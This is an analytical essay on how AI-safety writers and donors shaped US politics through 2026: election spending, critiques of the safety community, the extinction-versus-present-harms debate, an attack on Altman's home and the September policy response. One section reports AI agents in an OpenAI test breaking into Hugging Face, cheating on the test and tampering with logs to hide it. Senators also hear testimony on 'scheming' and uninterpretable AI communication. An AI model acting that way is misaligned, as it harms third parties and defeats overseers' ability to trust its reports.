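Some Trump supporters suspect that the conservative side of the safety campaign isn't what it seems. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes how effective altruists helped start Humans First, a group aimed at Trump's supporters. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined before release. The group's origins are relevant to whether it is a grassroots movement, but Bannon had plenty of his own reasons to distrust AI companies.

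AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to a count by Transformer that Gage cites. The industry dominates lobbying, but its side spent only $27.9 million on these elections, while groups favouring safety rules or attacking the AI industry spent $44.4 million. The total is far below the sums the groups had announced, partly because it includes only spending for or against federal candidates and partly because Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million left.

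| Network | Where its money came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The two founders of a16z gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million | Lost its three competitive general-election races; most of its winners had safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, AI researchers and undisclosed donors | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
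| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The last row, which Gage describes as eleven wins out of eleven, covers only ten candidates because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a wave year for Democrats. Both groups care mainly about who controls AI and who profits from it, so even a real victory for them would not be a victory for the writers who fear extinction.

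Public First's results suggest that party mattered far more than AI money. It supported candidates from both parties with the same message. Of the Public First candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won with the backing of the industry's network, while Public First backed his Republican opponent.

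Isolating the effect of the advertising would require comparing places that saw it with similar places that didn't. Suppose a Republican who won by four points in 2024 lost by three in 2026, a swing of seven points. If similar districts without AI money swung by six, the ads might account for one point, and the candidate would have lost by two without them. Even this comparison would be unreliable, because super PACs choose their races, and a group that wants a good record will put money into contests it already expects to win.

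Sludge found that Leading the Future's early ads mostly didn't mention AI, a tactic the cryptocurrency industry had used in the previous election. A voter persuaded by an ad about something else hasn't expressed an opinion on AI regulation, whoever paid for the ad.

The local votes on data centres are easier to interpret, because ballot measures have no party label. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Opponents of data centres usually talk about electricity prices, water and noise. The AI industry's clearest electoral defeat in 2026 therefore came on an issue that the writers and donors concerned with extinction had done little to raise.

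## Objections to the writers' expertise and accountability

Critics could still ask why governments should listen to these writers even if all AI safety funding came from small donors with no stake in any AI company. Many of the writers know one another and read the same things. Nobody elected them, they compete with other causes for politicians' time, and some tell large audiences that everyone may soon die.

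### A close community that checks its own work

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone likely to make different mistakes. Suppose five people check an argument, and each has a one in three chance of missing its main flaw. All five will miss it about once in 243 times if their mistakes are independent, but one time in three if they learned the subject from the same books and share the same blind spot. In the second case, the writer will still believe that five people have checked the argument.

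*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an April 2024 paper by UCLA researcher Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton, examines how the people who work on AI safety produce and spread their ideas. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the team began in 2022 by looking at who received grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. They then studied web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

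Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts with a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Ahmed and colleagues, whose use of the term emphasises shared values and ways of producing knowledge, concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the distant future had merged into one such community, whose social life and research support each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Ahmed told Overthink that much of this forum research is not peer reviewed, and that people build on one another's posts very quickly because they think the problem is urgent.

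The study examines how a community holds together, not whether its members are right about AI. The team chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so the study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, for example, research on AI bias. The way the paper itself was published suggests that such closedness is common. It appeared in a special issue of a journal, and Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had looked for papers about power that hadn't found a home elsewhere. The contributors then helped review one another's work.

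Shared values may be harder for insiders to notice than shared factual assumptions. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these circles before becoming a critic, told Hendrix that the literature on existential risk hardly ever discusses what a good future would look like to Muslims, feminists or indigenous communities. This matters because the usual definition of existential risk includes a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and someone has to decide which prospects count. A voter can want to prevent extinction without wanting to colonise space. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the usual reply, that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. This is a good argument for a law on reporting accidents, but a weaker one for a plan that decides who will control superintelligence.

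For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the community's standard views than he had expected, though he warned that they were not a representative sample. Some of them shared the critics' concerns, and insularity was one of the mistakes they complained about most, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

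Open Philanthropy has also paid for criticism of its assumptions about AI. It gave $50,000 to an essay arguing that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and $37,500 to one putting the chance that AI would deceive its makers by default at under 1%. But prize competitions are one of the four activities in Ahmed's study. Both sides can use this example, because Open Philanthropy invited criticism of its views and also decided which criticism deserved a prize.

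The writers do argue in public, as they did over SURA, but mostly about how to respond to the danger. People who doubt that the danger exists seldom take part, because they have little reason to spend years on a forum about it.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes stricter rules for safety research. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, but safety researchers have to show what it won't do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. A thousand tests would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million uses.

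Navaie sets out eight principles, and a reviewer would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each. Researchers would announce their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data unless doing so was dangerous, and keep them usable. They would report failures as well as successes, disclose their funding, and claim no more than the evidence supports. For a major safety claim, they would commission at least one attempt by outsiders to break the result, and publish the criticism beside the paper. They would also keep a running list of what they don't know and label speculation clearly.

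Navaie tried a shorter checklist on ten papers. Nine discussed their own limitations properly, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small, and Navaie did all the scoring. Even so, Navaie calculates that probably no more than about 28% of such papers cite an independent check.

These rules are for research papers. Someone who publishes five newsletters a week can't commission a hostile review of each one. But a writer can easily disclose funding and label guesses, and an organisation can pay someone outside the community to attack its draft law before a legislator sees it. Of these steps, outside review would best answer Ahmed's criticism, as long as the reviewer isn't another regular on the same forums.

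### Bloggers and aviation engineers

Faine Greenwood, who writes the blog *Little Flying Robots*, makes the complaint more rudely. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asks readers to imagine that the United States had ignored its aviation engineers when small drones arrived, and thinks the country is handling generative AI in almost exactly this way. In the imagined case, the country pays recent graduates and "oddball drone bloggers" to think about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and use drones to wipe out humanity, rather than studying how drones might hit passenger jets or fall on people's heads. The bloggers go to the same parties as the drone companies' staff, and the companies suggest that these friends should oversee them. Meanwhile, the real experts are out of work and drones keep hitting planes.

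Much of the piece is mockery, but it makes a serious argument about accountability. Aviation engineers have qualifications that outsiders can check, and they study accidents that have happened. The agency that employs them has to publish its draft rules, answer significant comments and defend the result in court. Bloggers who advise Congress don't have to follow any such process, and if their advice is bad, they may only lose some subscribers.

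Greenwood's comparison is weak because it uses an absurd danger, dogs growing thumbs. He thereby assumes that the danger from AI is also absurd, which is what the two sides disagree about. Nobody has seen a dog start to grow thumbs, whereas OpenAI's agents did get out of a test in July 2026 and attack another company.

Aviation safety also depends on a long record of flights and crashes, from which engineers learn what tends to fail and how often. Navaie points out that AI alignment researchers have no such record and no agreed list of ways a system could fail. On loss of control, then, the bloggers had no established profession to displace. Greenwood's case is much stronger for fraud, hiring discrimination or data centres, where lawyers, economists and engineers have relevant experience. Greenwood partly blames the sidelining of such experts on the Trump administration's attacks on universities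 and nonprofits, for which the writers can't be held responsible.

The writers can fairly say that they paid attention early, citing LessWrong's first discussions and the parts of Kokotajlo's 2021 story that came true. This is good evidence that they understood where the technology was heading, but weaker evidence that they know what governments should do, because predicting that models will improve and drafting a law that survives in court are different skills. Yudkowsky was already paying attention in 2000, but at that time he wanted to build superhuman intelligence as fast as possible.

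They also publish their reasoning, so strangers can find mistakes. A pseudonymous critic criticized the timing model behind *AI 2027* in detail, and the team corrected parts of it and later graded its own predictions. Mowshowitz often corrects his posts after sending them. But nobody can force a writer to correct mistakes. Balsa's website overstated how far the 2025 export rule would have cut trade, and an exporter who noticed had no court or inspector to complain to. Published reasoning is also of limited use to a congressional aide who has ten minutes to read it.

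Even real expertise doesn't give anyone the right to decide. Burrell, who has a computer science degree, told Hendrix that it was dangerous to let people with technical degrees make all the decisions about AI just because the subject is complicated. Her warning applies to AI companies and bloggers, and would apply to Greenwood's engineers if they were accountable to no one.

The bloggers don't regulate AI, despite Greenwood's title. Newsom could veto SB 1047 regardless of what Mowshowitz thought of it, and Ball and Hogarth answered to elected politicians once they were in government. Officials can treat a writer like an expert witness, who explains the evidence and faces cross-examination but doesn't decide the verdict. This works only if someone questions the writer's claims, and a senator whose only adviser on AI comes from the same community as the writer may not know what to ask.

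### Extinction and present harms

Many people who study AI's current harms think talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread*, calls the apocalyptic statements of AI company heads "a misdirection play". He argues that their calls for national or even global rules, which may take years, distract from the stricter tests they could impose on their own products now. He thinks that even people who fear the worst should begin with guardrails against cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud, and that these small steps would also prepare governments to shut AI down if that ever became necessary.

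Barrett criticizes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Several of the independent writers would agree with much of his criticism, since they too think a company head who believes the technology is dangerous should act without waiting for everyone else.

The more general complaint, that speculative risks distract from present problems, does apply to the writers. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Ahmed told Hendrix that when policymakers bring in people to discuss speculative risks, they lose time for problems whose solutions they could test now. One of her examples of a speculative risk was biological weapons, because instructions for making them had been online for decades. Two years later, Barrett mentioned an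 Anthropic report on criminals and state-backed groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Some dangers that looked speculative in 2024 are now present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about other harms. The experiments took place in 2024 and included 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each sample was balanced for gender and political views.

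One group in each experiment read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

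The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised it. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

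In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Running many tests makes it more likely that some results will look significant by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They asked the question again in the third experiment and found no drop.

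The study is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias and job losses. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took it as proof that the whole claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

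Her caution is justified because survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but legislators have limited time. If a committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year and spends four on loss of control, it has six left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about fraud as ever. The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, whereas members of Congress have been hearing about extinction for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

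Barrett unintentionally gives an example of how questions about AI compete for time. At a meeting with their congresswoman in New Jersey in September 2026, his neighbours asked about both data centres and self-improving machines taking over the world. They evidently cared about both, but each question took up part of the same morning. According to Hendrix, Senator Schumer went round the room at one of his AI forums asking people for their p(doom). That left less time for other subjects, though the guests did include the head of Data & Society, a group that studies AI's effects on people now.

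Transformer reports that many safety advocates have had the reverse fear, that taking up jobs or child safety would push extinction risk out of any law that passes. Anton Leicht still thinks a popular movement might drop the issue. If each side thinks the other's issues could crowd out its own, both probably believe that political attention is scarce.

The conflict is reduced because some measures serve both camps, and Bristow and colleagues found that the two support many of the same proposals. Whistleblower protection, for instance, helps an employee who reports a biased hiring tool as much as one who reports a dangerous model. To find out whether extinction has crowded out other subjects, researchers would have to count hearings, staff hours and sections of bills before and after 2023, and allow for the overall growth in legislative work on AI, rather than survey the public.

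### Violence and despair

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege he threatened, in front of guards, to set fire to the offices and kill the people inside, and that he was carrying a document listing AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, so neither side had yet had to prove its account.

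Transformer reports that earlier in the year the accused man published Substack posts about death, destiny and existential risk. Over about two years, he had also reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

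If these reports are right, he was thinking about extinction from AI and spent time among people who discussed it. They don't show that an essay or a conversation led him to attack anyone, or that he would have stayed at home without it. If he was psychotic, he might have fixed on some other subject instead, or this one might have shaped what he did while he was ill. Within two days, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to him and were released while the investigation continued.

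Even apart from this case, there is a worry that alarming language could lead to violence. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that no government will stop them, could conclude that killing one of them would save billions of lives. Almost no readers would act on that, but if a popular writer's warning reached five million people and one in a million of them turned violent, there would be five attackers, and the writer would have no way of knowing who they were.

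PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Other people in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack, according to Transformer. But on Reddit and Instagram, people with no apparent interest in superintelligence joked about the attack or offered to pay the suspect's bail, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. Hostility to rich executives is evidently common even among people who have never read about extinction risk from AI.

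Safety groups have also faced violent language from their own side. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the labs and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want AI development shut down. The Center's control over its staff does not extend to strangers who read its warnings.

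Transformer responds to the general worry by pointing to climate campaigners, who have warned of catastrophe for decades without causing the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. It suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is reassuring but loose, because climate change happens over decades, while some AI writers expect catastrophe within a few years, which makes elections and lawsuits look less useful. A better test would compare threats and attacks across movements of similar size, allowing for how urgent each one's message is.

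If the danger is real, staying quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than speaking, but writers can still word their warnings carefully. Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes referred to governments enforcing an international agreement, but most people saw it without the rest of the essay. A writer who expects to be quoted out of context can say in the same sentence who should act and by what lawful means.

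There is less evidence about despair. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure over AI, so they were mainly looking for what would get people to act. Their findings suggest that many people avoid the subject, which is different from despair. To detect despair, researchers would have to follow readers of these newsletters for months and compare them with similar people who don't read them.

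Sherman now says the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference", which is much harder for a writer who has just told them that humanity will probably lose.

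## How much did the writers change? The test of September 2026

Critics and admirers both have reasons to exaggerate the writers' influence. A think tank raises money by describing its successes, and a journalist who exposes a hidden network has a better story if the network is powerful. September 2026 offers a chance to check how much influence the writers had. For several weeks, politicians in Washington argued about whether people could lose control of AI, a question the writers had spent years wanting them to discuss.

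### Why credit is hard to assign

Many groups usually ask for the same thing. Suppose twenty groups want a law protecting AI whistleblowers, any five of them would be enough to persuade the committee, and the law passes. It would still have passed if any one group had not existed, so each group's counterfactual influence is zero, even though the law would have failed if none of them had asked for it.

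Groups also publicise their successes more than their failures. If ten groups each support ten bills, and one of each group's bills passes, their donors will hear much more about the ten successes than the ninety failures. Balsa's guess that it deserved 1% to 3% of the credit for a rule change is a rare exception.

Officials could say how much the writers influenced them, but they seldom say where they got an idea. On November 19, 2026, three members of the House published an outline of a bill on frontier AI. One of them, Don Beyer, explained its urgency by citing "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. He may have meant Geoffrey Hinton, METR, a newsletter or the heads of AI companies, and the quotation doesn't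 show which of them influenced him.

A group could make its influence easier to judge by publishing its requests before a bill appears and grading itself afterwards, as Kokotajlo's team does with its forecasts. Advocacy groups rarely do this, so the next best method is to look for evidence that fits one explanation of events better than its rivals.

### Five conditions for expert influence

Political scientists have studied when experts persuade governments. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied their work to people who study, build or campaign about AI. Belfield defines an epistemic community as a group of experts who share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Nuclear scientists and strategists formed one before the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences.

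Belfield takes five conditions for such a community's success from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

1. The issue is uncertain, and people care about it.
2. The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
3. The field has "policy field coherence": respected numbers, a technical subject, and goals that fit existing institutions.
4. The experts get involved early, or while officials are still treating the issue as a technical one.
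5. The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their competitors.

The writers now easily meet the first condition. Nobody can calculate the risk, and by September 2026 it was on the front pages. Belfield thought the sense of crisis might fade as AI became familiar, but he expected the issue to stay politically important. He also noted that jumps in AI's abilities could keep creating new problems, and they have.

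The writers' access to government is uneven. Former fellows work across Washington and the vice president has read *AI 2027*, but senior White House officials call a16z first. The writers also aren't especially good at predicting what governments will do, as Kokotajlo's second thoughts about *AI 2040* suggest.

Policy field coherence probably best explains which of the writers' proposals succeed. METR's time horizons are the kind of numbers officials respect, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often AI systems will escape control, let alone for extinction. Airlines and drug companies already report accidents to the government, so a duty to report AI incidents looks familiar to a legislator, unlike a worldwide moratorium with foreign inspectors in American data centres.

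The writers' best chance to shape the debate came early, before most politicians had taken a position. By 2026 both sides had super PACs. Belfield warned that the opportunity for influence might shrink as the issue became more political, though he didn't expect it to disappear. The writers can still influence technical details, such as who may test AI models for the government.

The writers also disagree with one another about Anthropic, open models and whether one company should stop alone, while the argument that America must beat China can be stated in one sentence. But the industry was also divided in September.

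These conditions suggest that the writers should have some influence over what politicians discuss and over modest technical rules, but much less over whether AI development slows down. Belfield describes a similar result in the campaign against autonomous weapons. More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, and diplomats discussed the subject at the UN for years, but they had not agreed on a ban when he wrote.

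The fit isn't strong evidence, because the conditions have no cut-off points. Someone who already knows what happened can always decide that access was good enough, or that the coalition was too divided. Belfield also worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was describing a community he belonged to.

### From the July attack to the October appointment

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with about 10,000 AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported what METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators about it. About 1,200 of the agents began using a shared message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs.

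By August 5 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news by September 9. He had worked on making models more capable, and he warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, 高's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, covered his later testimony. By September 14 the site had reported that his resignation post had passed 100 million views. On September 11 it reported that a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as fear of change. President Trump said that week that he wasn't concerned about AI's risks and was focused on staying ahead of China, as Hendrix noted.

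On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with three proposals. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though those governments' compliance would be hard to check.

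Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. David Sacks replied that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that customers dislike unpredictable AI and that companies could be sued for the damage it does, so caution was "simply good business".

Congress considered AI legislation but passed none. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The next day, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies had a duty to make AI safe, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting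 guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus and Trump opposed regulation.

On September 16 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a smaller bill that would have required AI companies to have a kill switch under their own control. Kennedy thought his idea was the only feasible one. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless any senator objects. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

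A week later Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, reported that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI in his UN speech. But at a summit that week, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for discussing serious security incidents.

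On September 29 Trump signed an executive order on AI, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Hawley held his hearing on "rogue AI" the next day. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This put Clayton, who runs the country's spy agencies, in charge of the White House's work on AI, including its economic policy.

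### Three explanations

Politicians may have acted because AI agents had attacked a company and an insider had resigned in protest. Years of writing may have given politicians a way to understand these events and a list of people to call. Or perhaps neither the events nor the writing mattered much, because the companies and electoral politics decided what the government did. The evidence should differ in at least three places depending on which explanation is mostly right.

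| | Incidents and insiders | Years of writing | Companies and elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks to officials | Investigators, victims and former employees | People from the writers' forums and organisations | Company heads |
| Which phrases recur | Descriptions of the attacks | Terms used on the forums years earlier | Innovation, China and self-regulation |
| What the government adopts | Rules on testing, containment and liability | Measures the writers had already proposed | Whatever the largest companies will sign |

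The timing suggests that incidents and insiders had more effect than the writers did. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed that September. Both were widely read, but neither prompted a reaction in Washington like the one in the weeks after Coxon resigned.

The effects of the attack and the resignation are harder to separate. The White House was already negotiating with companies in August, before Coxon left. Congress is usually away that month, so senators alarmed by the attack in July might have waited until September to act anyway. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported on September 9 that Bernie Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing the following week. Sanders may have started planning it before he heard of Coxon.

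Belfield argues that employees' objections influence AI companies partly because the companies compete for a small number of skilled people, who can do real damage by leaving or refusing to work on something. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing a Pentagon project called Maven, and in June Google announced it wouldn't renew the contract.

The power researchers have because they can quit may not last. Coxon told the New York City Council in October that in his last job he had, in a sense, been trying to automate himself, and that AI now writes most of the code. A company that needs fewer researchers loses less when one quits, though the publicity can still hurt it.

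### Who testified

Sanders invited Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to his private briefing on September 16 (Stan 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Cotra had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and AI safety researchers already knew her for a long forecast she wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020 about when AI would transform the world.

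Hawley's five witnesses were Painter, Kokotajlo, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, the law professor Paul Ohm, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. Altman declined to appear. No one from Hugging Face was on the panel, which is a little surprising if the senators mainly wanted to hear about the attack.

Coxon testified in New York on October 5 at the request of the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). He appeared with Kokotajlo and with Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who had posted his work on LessWrong for years. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff by video link, reportedly after a threat of subpoenas. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the companies' staff couldn't say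 how big the risk was.

Investigators and former employees got most of the invitations, which fits the first explanation. But many of these people came from organisations and forums that the writers and their donors had helped to build. The attack made senators want a witness, and METR had one who knew what had happened. Without METR, the public might never have learned about the message board.

METR's role is probably the best evidence for the second explanation, though it is stronger evidence for the influence of institutions than of newsletters. None of these witnesses writes a newsletter for a living. Kokotajlo comes closest, but he is also a former OpenAI employee, so his invitations fit the first explanation just as well. Even Coxon is hard to classify. Some critics think his resignation was orchestrated, but a simpler possibility is that he had read the same arguments as everyone else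 in AI safety and believed them before he saw anything alarming at work.

Sanders, Hawley and Menin, too, already wanted to act and chose witnesses who would help. Trump's guests on September 29, by contrast, included Musk, Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The witnesses could influence what senators asked, but the company heads were signing an agreement.

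### Which phrases spread

Several terms from AI safety forums came up at the Senate hearing. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots", a phrase people in the field had long used for smaller accidents that might alarm the world before a disaster. He also described models "scheming" against their users. Witnesses discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Yudkowsky was writing about this before he founded LessWrong.

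The senators' questions are better evidence of influence than the testimony, because witnesses use their own vocabulary. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Uninterpretable communication between AI systems had been a specialist's worry when *AI 2027* made it a turning point in its story. Gallego may have picked up the idea from the other testimony that day, but either way it reached him through people in AI safety.

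Senator Joni Ernst made the opposing argument that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause", much as Vance had said the year before. Gallego doubted that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let rogue AI agents operate freely. The writers had at least got senators to argue about whether slowing down was possible, but they hadn't won the argument.

The writers also picked up phrases from the companies. Amodei used "pace the frontier" on September 12. Eighteen days later Kokotajlo used it in the Senate to complain that the companies hadn't done so.

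The writers' best-known term spread the furthest, but its meaning changed. Bostrom's 2014 book made "superintelligence" widely known as a word for machines that far surpass people at thinking. Trump's order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for all AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so a federal report would now use the term even for chatbots that answer tax questions.

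Nothing shows that Trump got the term from the writers, and he could have got it from AI companies, which had been using it in their publicity. His use of it could still cause the writers trouble. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would put a Cabinet-level department in charge of policing the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Scripps News). If the official word for a chatbot is also "superintelligence", voters could easily think the bill would ban chatbots.

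### What the order and the accord require

The executive order specifies what federal agencies should call AI. The safety promises are in a separate one-page accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Companies won't be fined for breaking it, though they may be embarrassed.

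The writers had supported outside evaluation for years, and SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory. But Amodei had also offered it 17 days before the signing, so the idea could easily have entered the accord through him. A voluntary version is much weaker. If a company can choose its evaluator and decide how much to show them, it can meet the terms and still avoid unwelcome findings.

The writers' arguments were more prominent that month than ever, but they lost on their main demand. Basu summed up the accord's message to the companies as press ahead, sound optimistic and police yourselves. The following day, Kokotajlo asked the Senate for nearly the opposite, saying the government should intervene to slow the race. MIRI wants a treaty with inspectors, but Trump had just rejected international control at the UN.

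These terms fit the third explanation best. The day before the signing, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), in which experts said the two companies seemed to want public favour and control over their own safety rules. Self-regulation gave them much of that control.

But Amodei had also asked for limits on the rate of progress, and he told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks, who had mocked Amodei's essay, was delighted with the accord. It therefore looks more like an agreement that six rivals could sign and a president opposed to regulation was happy to accept than like a victory for the company that raised the alarm.

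Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*, whose authors consider it dangerous for the government to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sixteen months after saying he had read it, Vance praised that policy (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The alarm had some effect on the administration. Trump had spent the previous winter trying to stop states from regulating AI, and now he wanted companies to promise him audits. He had also agreed to discuss AI incidents with China, a very small step towards the sort of deal Kokotajlo's team wants. The attack on Hugging Face and the public reaction to Coxon are the most likely reasons for both changes, since the writers had asked for much the same things a year earlier without success.

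### What Congress has done since

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. The election, which is the event most likely to change federal AI policy, therefore had little to do with anyone's arguments about AI.

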